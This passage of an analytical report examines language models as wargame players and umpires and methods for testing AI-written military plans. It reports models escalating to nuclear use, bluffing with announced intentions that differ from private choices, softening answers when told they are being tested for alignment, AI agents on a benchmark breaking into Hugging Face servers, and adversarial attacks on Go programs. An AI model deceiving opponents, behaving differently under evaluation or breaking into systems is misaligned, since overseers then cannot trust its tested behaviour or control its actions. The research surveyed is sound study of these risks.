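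A staff can also use the methods in sequence. It could first play a few loosely structured games with inventive Red players and write down every reply that hurt the plan. It could then turn the most damaging replies into fixed rules and replay that part of the game many times, varying one assumption at a time, to learn whether the damage depended on a lucky roll or a doubtful figure for missile range.

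Precise measurement takes many games, though. The SIGNAL experiment included more than 200 in each condition, and its result is still imprecise. If the rate of nuclear use without the smaller weapons was 73 percent, the rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 81 percent. A military staff with two weeks and one room of officers can't approach even that precision.

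## Language models as players and umpires

A staff with two weeks and one room of officers could play far more games if software replaced some of the players. In the 1980s, the RAND Strategy Assessment System let officers play against programs that followed experts' rules. These programs could choose only from moves their programmers had listed, so they were no use in open games, where a player may answer a blockade with any action he can describe. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read an account of a crisis and write a reply. Open games can therefore now run without people, though a language model may still be a poor opponent for testing a plan.

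### How such a game runs

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which every player is a series of requests to a language model. Each request, or prompt, contains a persona (a short description of who the player is and what he wants), a record of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model answers in ordinary prose. If the two sides should know different things, each gets its own incomplete record.

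Each side writes its plan without seeing the other's. A control program passes the plans to a model acting as umpire and tells it to combine them into a narrative of the next month. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction made the umpire add events that no leader had ordered. The narrative goes into the record, and the next turn starts from there. Because the model picks its words partly at random, each run comes out differently, so designers can replay the game and count how often each outcome occurs. A person can play any role, including umpire.

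Some experiments give players a menu of moves, which makes the moves easy to count, and some use fixed rules to settle the results. A language model umpire has more freedom than fixed rules allow but makes mistakes of its own. In Snow Globe, its most common mistakes were repeating earlier results and inventing plans that no player had made. An invented plan could ruin the test, since the umpire might supply the reserve battalion that Blue forgot.

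### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a single model play all eight countries in each run, which lasted 14 simulated days. Each day every country picked from 27 actions, and a model then summarized the new state of the world. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* later adapted the design to study legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

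Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. The countries it played averaged 6.37 escalation points. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut that average to 3.33. Telling the model to write out de-escalation strategies before acting cut it to 2.76. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

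Fewer than 50 extra words more than halved the countries' aggression. This is useful to an office that wants a calmer adviser but awkward for a staff that wants an opponent, because the experiment doesn't show which version is closer to a real government.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams with the same briefing. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 roughly matched the experts' frequency on 10 actions, and GPT-4o, the newest model, did so on 9.

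The simulated discussions were less lifelike than the decisions. One model wrote all the players' lines, and the players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required them to discuss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did.

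Unlike Lamparth and colleagues, Hogan and Brennen found that personas made a large difference in a simulated dispute between two leaders over a province. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had a "dove" persona, in 4 when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. The most likely reason is that the hawk persona amounted to an order to pursue the leader's aim "even if it requires starting a war". Lamparth and colleagues had described temperaments and left the president's priorities unchanged. Models may follow a stated goal much more readily than a stated character.

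In a third early study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models nearly the same Taiwan crisis and let them answer in their own words. They compared 20 answers from each model to an identical prompt, scoring the differences from 0 (the same text) to about 1 (unrelated). Swapping in synonyms scores 0.08 and rearranging sentences 0.17, so they treated 0.25 or more as a difference in meaning. All five models showed such differences. With the models' randomness turned off, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could still change the advice, for most models by more than the randomness had.

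This inconsistency would be alarming in an adviser but is less of a fault in an opponent, since Red should try different things. Still, a staff would want the variety to come from Red's strategy and not from the wording of the briefing.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more demanding game. Two models led rival nuclear powers through one of seven crises, some with a deadline and some without. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to full nuclear war, described in words without numbers to show which were more extreme. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with something more violent, and only that model was told it was an accident.

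Payne ran 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a match against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or worse | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

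Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from the accident rule, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose its one deliberately.

Every player was a model, so the games can't show that people would have behaved better under the same rules, however shocking these rates look. The rules also affect how players behave, as the gap between SIGNAL and the cabinet game showed, and Payne's rules encouraged fighting. Every match had a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout.

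Two of Payne's findings matter more for anyone choosing a Red. First, the models bluffed well. In one crisis with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then chose a large nuclear strike that the accident rule turned into full war. Gemini had noted the pattern of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack. Second, in 21 games no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. A Red that never concedes could not have played Nikita Khrushchev, who withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

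League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same violence but didn't see it at first. In their game, Red and Blue were nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and the players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The crisis ended with some nuclear demonstrations but no war. They then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still avoided war. In the third version they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

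League and Dawson offer this as a rival to an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think models escalate because their training text is full of deterrence theory and contains little about backing down. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right from only a few runs of each version. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because players chose their own aims and had no menu. They cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations, but in his results section that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts.

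The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. Hogan and Brennen changed only the leaders' stated goals, and war became far more common. But Payne's three models played under the same rules and still differed widely. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing, while Claude typically went as far as a strategic nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in those games, and every time when there was a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but the change resembles what Rubel saw in human players, who take more risks because a game has a last move.

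### Models beside students, and models on their best behaviour

In a study a month later, models of the same generation appeared very cautious. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four simulations that American universities had run with groups of students, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. Each group played one country or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. Six models, including GPT-5.2, received the same reading and menus.

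The models' choices matched the students' 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models' choices did in the second round. The study also does not show how often a second group of students would have matched the first.

The models mostly justified their choices by citing stability and de-escalation, and rarely the need to beat an adversary. Solopova and colleagues warn that this may limit how well models represent power-seeking governments. The prompt they print has the model act as a think-tank analyst and choose for every actor in both rounds in a single answer, whereas the students learned the first-round results before choosing again. The model therefore had no opponent to beat and no results to react to, which could explain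 both its focus on stability and the drop in agreement.

Some studies compare models with people only indirectly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), about a bargaining game over Greenland, compares the models' behaviour with data on past crises and with foreign-policy benchmarks. No people played the game, though the paper proposes that students or experts play it. The game's designers planned 3,840 games but did not complete them all.

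A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it has been told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and asked for 12,800 ratings in all. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding it cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for all 20 models.

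The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models with it. Ratings from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fell from about 27 to almost zero whatever the facts were.

Chupilkin's task was a single rating, not a wargame, and the sentence he added was unusually blunt, so his result doesn't show that a model would soften just because it recognised an exercise. But it does give staff a reason to run the same scenario with and without wording that mentions tests, safety or evaluation, and compare the moves, before trusting a model that plays Red mildly.

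### Umpires made of text

A model that umpires a wargame has more power than one that plays in it. Downes-Martin has long argued that the adjudicator is a wargame's dominant player, because he controls the reality that everyone else sees. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when models do both jobs, their language determines both what each side attempts and what happens. He lists escalation through adjudication and opaque rulings among five ways such games fail, and calls for an auditable safety case before any such game informs policy.

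Researchers who use models to grade other models' work have found that the graders tend to favour longer answers, answers listed in certain positions, and their own writing. The last bias would matter in a game where one model both wrote Red's moves and ruled on them.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) argues that AI researchers focus too much on which model should act as grader and neglect the procedure it follows, though military umpires have been designing such procedures for two centuries. He tested this argument on 378 moves from nine games about the aftermath of a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The games loosely followed the matrix format, in which players argue for why a move should work. A fixed script supplied the moves and each player's claimed odds of success.

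A 20-sided die settled every move. For example, a player might claim a 60 percent chance of success and roll a 10. Under the rulebook, a 60 percent chance meant a target of 9, and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when free to use its own judgment, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Epstein kept the dice fixed and asked each model to rule on the same moves again. The table shows how many results changed.

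| Procedure | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The rulebook sets the target and the model may adjust it | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| The model sets the target itself | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed the result only about three percentage points more often than asking the same model twice. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the reversals went in both directions and the total number of successes rose by only eight, so the success rate alone would not have shown how many results had changed.

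The changes mattered where a conclusion depended on few rulings. One published finding from the games, that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed each time the same model repeated the rulings. A finding that depended on 190 rulings barely changed. Epstein therefore proposes that anyone who publishes AI rulings should state the procedure, how often the judge contradicts itself, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

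He acknowledges that none of this shows which rulings were right. No human umpires judged the same moves, and the exercise came from his own organisation. The rulebook also gave players a bonus for listing more arguments for a move than against it, and the average chance of success rose from the 59 percent that players claimed to 74 percent. The panel members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, which would be worrying in a human umpire.

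When a language model umpires a wargame, a plan's failure often depends on one ruling, so the staff should have the model repeat that ruling several times before accepting the result. This takes almost no time or money, but it catches only inconsistency. Someone who knows the weapons involved, such as mines or missiles, is needed to catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Global 21 and Mindgame

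Armed forces are adopting these tools more cautiously than the experiments might suggest. In Global 21, the Naval War College's largest game, the organisers used AI for analysis. Compton and colleagues call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for it. Analysts fed game data into MAGE, an Air Force Wargaming Institute system that picked out key findings during play. They kept its findings separate from their own, then compared the two.

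According to Compton and colleagues, language models used to analyse wargames can struggle to recognise which player decisions mattered, connect information from different sources and pick out the important events in a large battle. Keeping the models' findings separate from those of human analysts is a sensible precaution, since an analyst who reads the model's summary first may stop looking for anything else.

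The Marine Corps plans a tournament called Mindgame, in which service members and defense civilians will fight an AI opponent online with drone swarms and carrier groups. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that play would run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so the results are still months away.

Mindgame's opponent, from a company called Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory rather than a language model to generate and compare courses of action. The language model is used only after the game, to discuss it with the human player and suggest improvements. Commercial simulation software determines the outcome of combat, so the opponent can't win by writing persuasively, though it might win by exploiting a fault in the software. It can also discover only what the software can represent, a limit like the one SIGNAL's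 cards impose.

### Predicting an enemy or breaking a plan

Margo Cohen (2026) doubts in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that language models will ever play a matrix game as a professional does. She argues that people bring grudges, favourites and poor memories to a game, and that this is part of its value because real decisions in war involve them too. A model knows more than any official and forgets in different ways. She adds that models misunderstand why people play games, citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and that nobody can be confident that models would keep a game's secrets.

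James Moorhouse, an Australian wargamer, is much keener on using language models. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), he describes models playing a "decent (not perfect)" Red as fairly normal for teams that have put in the effort. He proposes running a scenario thousands of times with different openings, opponents and dice, then having people play a few games on the branches that matter. He concedes that models produce rulings that sound right but are wrong. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), he lets AI draft rulings but leaves the decision to a person.

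Cohen and Moorhouse disagree less than they seem to, because they value games for different purposes. Cohen wants a game to show how people decide. Her objection is strong when a staff wants to know what a particular enemy will do, and the experiments support it. Models matched experts on only about half the possible actions, and by the second round they matched students about as well as chance would. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research in which models resemble people on average but become more predictable as they grow more capable. Replaying a game a thousand times with a model as the enemy gives a precise estimate of how the model behaves, but the real enemy may behave differently.

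Red does not have to resemble anybody to find a move that breaks a plan. The move only has to be something the enemy could do. Many cheap runs help because a damaging reply, such as mining the harbour, might turn up in only one run in 500.

| Runs | Chance that the reply appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

Somebody still has to notice the reply. If the umpire also wrongly rules that the plan failed in one run in 20, a thousand runs will contain about two real failures and 50 false ones. Staff can tell them apart by having an engineer or an intelligence officer check the particular move behind each failure, but this means that a thousand runs take more of people's time than they seem to.

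If the model would never produce the mining idea, no number of runs will reveal it. Three thousand runs without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, far lower than any series of human games could achieve, but that limit would apply only to games against the same model, with the same prompt and umpire. Copies of one model share its blind spots, much as the Red players drawn from one pool shared theirs. Using models from several companies, changing Red's goals and occasionally seating an inventive human should all widen the search.

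Cohen's objection still has some force here. A commander who attacks out of spite or forgets an order can also break a plan, and a model that plays sensibly may do neither. A staff can partly correct for this by writing the spite into Red's orders, since models seem to follow stated goals. None of these studies measured how many workable replies a model finds that a good human Red misses. Researchers could test that fairly easily by giving a model and a human Red the same plan with several hidden flaws and counting how many each finds.

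## Testing plans written by AI

A language model can play Red, and it can also write Blue's plan. A commander can usually judge a junior officer's plan by reading it, because he has written many such plans himself. But an AI may draft a plan that nobody on the staff could have written, and the staff won't be able to tell by rereading it whether its strangest step is a mistake or the reason it works. If the plan can be carried out only once, they can't try it first to find out.

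Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare a commander given an AI's plan to General William Sherman in 1863. His superior, Ulysses Grant, wanted to leave his supply lines behind, march through enemy territory and attack Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, from the rear. Sherman expected a disaster, but Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair argue that the more original an AI's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. They add that any explanation the AI offers may be a comforting story with little connection to how it arrived at the plan.

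Vicksburg is a favorable example, since fewer people remember the reckless marches that ended the way Sherman feared this one would. Sherman also knew and trusted Grant, which gave him a reason to go along whatever he thought of the plan, and a staff has no such history with a new AI model.

### How good the plans are

The best public figures come from the US Air Force's DASH trials, in which software and human crews work on the same planning problems. In the second trial, reported in September 2025, they chose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software therefore took about 0.8 seconds per plan and the crew 320, which matches the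 "about 400 times faster" reported in Breaking Defense (2025).

General Claude added that some of the software's plans would not work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. The U.S. Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says that the software was about as accurate as the people after only two weeks of development. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

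Both accounts can be true if the people were often wrong too, and the third trial suggests that they were. Its problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, human crews typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans met that standard.

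The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best system against ordinary crews. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself and found that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. More importantly, a plan counts as viable if it could be carried out, for instance because the aircraft have enough fuel and can get there in time, but it can still lose to an enemy who reacts.

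At these speeds, reviewing plans takes far longer than producing them. In the second trial, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. Even if 97 percent were viable, nine of the 300 would not be. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that people can't easily verify such recommendations under time pressure, and that the software narrows the choices before anyone sees them.

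*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported quicker decisions in another battle-management experiment that summer. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a further round in September. Researchers are also working on plans that take an enemy into account from the start. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) applies game theory to drafting and matching courses of action, and *AGAMOTTO* (2026) presents a system that generates and evaluates tactical plans when time is short.

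All this concerns small tactical problems, which an experienced officer can check fairly quickly. Public evidence on systems that plan a whole operation is scarce. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, attribute this to military secrecy and companies' own restrictions. Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, says that senior leaders lack "credible proof of which tools improve" planning. The company would benefit from the trials it proposes, but admitting this doesn't help it sell its existing tools.

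Older measurements are a poor guide to how well current AI models plan. In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models and about 150 human volunteers questions drawn from a computer wargame. The volunteers scored 79.9 on reading the state of a battle and the best model scored 58.2, but models have improved so much since then that the gap may well have closed.

### The hole in a superhuman Go program

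The clearest evidence that a dedicated opponent finds flaws others miss comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory, and they capture groups of stones by completely surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Experts thought one of its moves was a mistake, but it turned out to be among the strongest of the match. KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, learned by playing millions of games against itself and became much stronger than any human.

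In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program solely to beat it. When this attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The attacker first beat KataGo by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while strict computer scoring favoured the attacker. Go players objected that people would have scored the position as an easy win for KataGo. The objection was reasonable, and the win looked like what Rubel calls a game artifact.

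The attack that the team published in 2023 did not depend on scoring. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

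KataGo's developers then trained it on examples of the trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on positions that contain the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers | 81% |
| A replacement network of a different design | 78% |

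Some defended programs resisted the old attacks, but the new attackers still won, mostly with variations on the ring. A staff that repairs a plan and replays only the attack that broke it could likewise be misled into thinking the plan is sound.

Finding flaws by attacking a plan is much easier in Go than in war. Go has exact rules, so there was no dispute about whether KataGo's ring had been captured. Replaying a game takes little time or computation, and the attacker trained against the same program it would face. When Red defeats an invasion plan in a wargame, the flaw it exploited may exist only in the umpire's judgment, and no one can replay the war to check.

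The difficulty of finding flaws also helps the planner. A real enemy has one battle and no exact copy of Blue to practise on, so he may never find a flaw that Red found only on its ten-thousandth attempt. An enemy who steals the plan and has good simulations has a better chance of finding it.

### A test, step by step

The Go work and the experience with human wargames suggest a procedure for a plan written by AI.

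1. Freeze the plan. The staff saves the text, lists the assumptions behind it and writes down what would count as failure. Nobody changes anything during a round, because otherwise Blue will mend the plan from move to move and nobody will know which version won.
2. Give Red the full text. Red then has something close to what the Go attackers had, and its search for a way to beat the plan doesn't depend on guessing what Blue will do.
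3. Use opponents of different origin. These might include human officers, language models from several companies, and a program built on game theory like the one in the Marines' Mindgame tournament.
4. Have people check the adjudication. They needn't review everything, but someone who knows mines or fuel or air defence should check each ruling that decided a game. If a model is the umpire, it should also repeat those rulings, as Epstein's models did.
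5. Revise the plan, then replay every attack that worked, with variations.
6. Test the revised plan against a Red team kept back until then, whose members have not seen the earlier games.

The last team can do this job only once. If it finds a flaw and the staff revises the plan again, the staff needs another unused team. It is therefore worth recruiting two or three at the start, before anyone feels that the plan is nearly finished.

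When a plan depends on deception, a Red player who has read the plan can't test the deception. A player who knows that the landing in the north is a feint can't show whether it would fool anyone. The staff should play some games with a Red that knows only what the enemy's scouts and spies could find out. When a fully informed Red wins, someone should ask how the enemy would learn the fact on which the win depended.

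The staff should put its own plan through the same games as the AI's, because the commander usually has to choose between plans and every plan has flaws. An AI-written plan that fails in four games out of twenty looks less alarming if the staff's own plan fails in eleven.

### How the test can mislead

If the same model writes the plan and plays Red, Red will probably overlook the same replies that the planner did. The Go program KataGo is an extreme example. It trained against copies of itself, and in millions of games they never attacked its ring-shaped groups of stones well enough for it to learn to defend them. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) similarly argues that when everyone on a staff relies on the same models, the staff loses the variety of thinking that would let someone notice what the models miss.

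Hill and Blair propose giving a problem to several independently developed AIs. If their answers agree, the commander can trust the result, just as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. If the answers differ, people investigate. Investigating disagreement is a good idea, but agreement between AIs is weaker evidence than the artillery comparison suggests. The ring trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs, which separate groups had built but trained by similar self-play. Agreement is also a poor test of original plans. If the best AI proposes something like Grant's march and the others side with Sherman, the rule will hold back the kind of plan that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to use.

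Umpires can make the opposite mistake and rule against a good idea because it is new to them. If the experts watching AlphaGo had been umpires, they would have scored its strange move as an error. They could see their mistake as the game continued, but in a wargame the umpire's ruling becomes the result. If Sherman had umpired a wargame of Grant's Vicksburg campaign, he might have ruled that Grant's army would starve.

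Umpires can best judge an unfamiliar step in a plan by splitting it into claims that people can check separately. An umpire who doubts that an army can live off the land can ask how many rations it carries, how much food the farms along the route hold and how many days the march takes. Umpires should also not know which plan came from the AI, since some would distrust it and others would be too impressed.

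Plans can also be fitted to the simulator. An AI that drafts hundreds of plans and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select the simulator's mistakes along with good ideas. Suppose an AI drafts 300 plans, each with a 50 percent chance of working, and the simulator estimates those chances with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest of the 300 estimates will average about 79 percent, although that plan's real chance is still 50 percent.

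The effect is larger when the AI can practise in the simulator, because it can learn to exploit a fault, such as ships that can't be hit in port. People do this too. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, warn that officers who know how an exercise works may learn to beat the scenario without learning to beat an opponent who adapts. They hope that AI-generated enemies will make exercises less predictable. The equivalent precaution for a plan is to run the final games under combat rules that someone else wrote and the planner has never used. A plan that wins only under the original rules probably depends on an error in them.

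### Estimating the flaws nobody found

If two Red teams have worked separately on the same frozen plan, the staff can use the overlap between their lists of flaws after the first rounds to estimate roughly how many both teams missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, its 8 must be 40 percent of the total, so the estimated total is

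10 × 8 / 4 = 20.

The teams know of 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, which leaves about six that neither found.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared flaws. It would be about 27 if the teams had 3 flaws in common and 16 if they had 5. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes useful instructions for a model that classifies failed AI sessions. Each failure needs a standard name, a one-sentence definition and a specific mechanism that would detect or prevent it. Similarly, two reports can count as one flaw if the same repair would fix both. The staff should also remove false flaws before counting, because an umpire's mistake that appears on only one list raises the estimate.

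Shared blind spots make the estimate of total flaws too low, possibly by a lot. The formula assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier than the rest for the other team to find. Suppose the plan has 40 flaws. Ten are easy, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each of them. The other 30 are hard, and each team has a 10 percent chance of finding each. On average, each team finds 11 flaws and they share 6.7, so the estimate is 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18, less than half the true total. If both teams consist of the same model, a great many flaws may be nearly impossible for either to find, and their lists will agree closely even though those flaws remain.

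Planting known flaws is one way to catch an estimate that is too low. Someone outside the Red teams adds ten flaws to Red's copy of the plan, such as a bridge too weak for the tanks or a fuel ship that arrives a day late, and keeps a list of them so that none ends up in the real plan. If the two teams together find 14 real flaws out of an estimated 20, and that estimate is right, they have found 70 percent of the real flaws and should find about seven of the ten planted ones. If they find only four, the 14 real flaws are more likely to be 40 percent of the total, which would be 35.

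Even this check will probably be optimistic. People can plant only flaws they can imagine, and the worst mistake in an AI's plan may be one they can't. Planting flaws also measures Red's ability to find faults in the text better than its ability to invent a new reply. A low score is therefore a strong reason to distrust the test, but a high score is only weak evidence in its favor. The count also doesn't reflect how serious each flaw is, and any one of the missing six could lose the battle.

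### Whether such games should inform a plan at all

Matlin demands an auditable safety case before a staff relies on games of this sort for planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence that outsiders can inspect, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce safety cases. The table gives an example of how each of Matlin's five failure modes could spoil a test of a plan.

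| Failure mode | How it could appear in a test |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A staff that already favours the plan cites the models' game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The umpire model rules that a convoy got through, and nobody can trace why |
| Role collapse | The model playing an enemy general starts to answer like a helpful assistant |
| Escalation through adjudication | The umpire's account of a small clash includes a missile strike that neither side ordered |
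| Failure of strategic imagination | No model thinks of mining the harbour |

Matlin adds that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings, and that a wargame isn't a safety case either. He still thinks open-ended games are useful today for stress-testing AI agents that influence decisions. In such a game, researchers would put the planning agent under pressure and watch how it fails.

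His rule rightly stops people from citing a clean run of games as a reason to go ahead, since no number of games can certify a plan. But applied strictly, it would also stop a staff from acting on a flaw that a model found, such as the mined harbour, even after a naval engineer had confirmed it. The engineer's check is enough evidence, wherever the idea came from.

Matlin is cautious about the models despite thinking them capable. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argued that AI systems were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning, and that this was a reason for more research into their safety. A stronger planner makes the problem harder because fewer people can check its work.

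An article in War on the Rocks raises a different objection, that model-only games rest on a "category error". It argues that wargaming is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, which is different from searching for the best reply to each move. On this view, games played only by models show how models behave but offer little insight into a nuclear war that humans would control. Payne is more hopeful. He thinks models will be a powerful tool for exploring crises if researchers can work out where the models reason like people and where they don't.

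The article's objection matters less when a staff only wants to find a reply that beats the plan, because a Red can find one even if it behaves as little like a human as the Go attacker did. The objection applies fully to the parts of a plan that depend on the enemy's feelings, such as a threat meant to make him back down. It may also weaken with time. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI in intelligence and decision support, so the enemy's reply to an AI-written plan may come partly from an AI.

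What staff should test depends on what the AI does once the operation starts. If it only writes a plan for people to carry out, they can test the plan, and the results continue to apply because the text is fixed. If the AI keeps choosing moves as events unfold, staff have to test the agent itself, and the results may no longer apply after its developer updates the model. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which used a simple three-player game to study how rules about losses affect AI agents' behaviour, applies its findings only to the seven model versions it tested. It treats certification as needing renewal because newer versions may behave differently.
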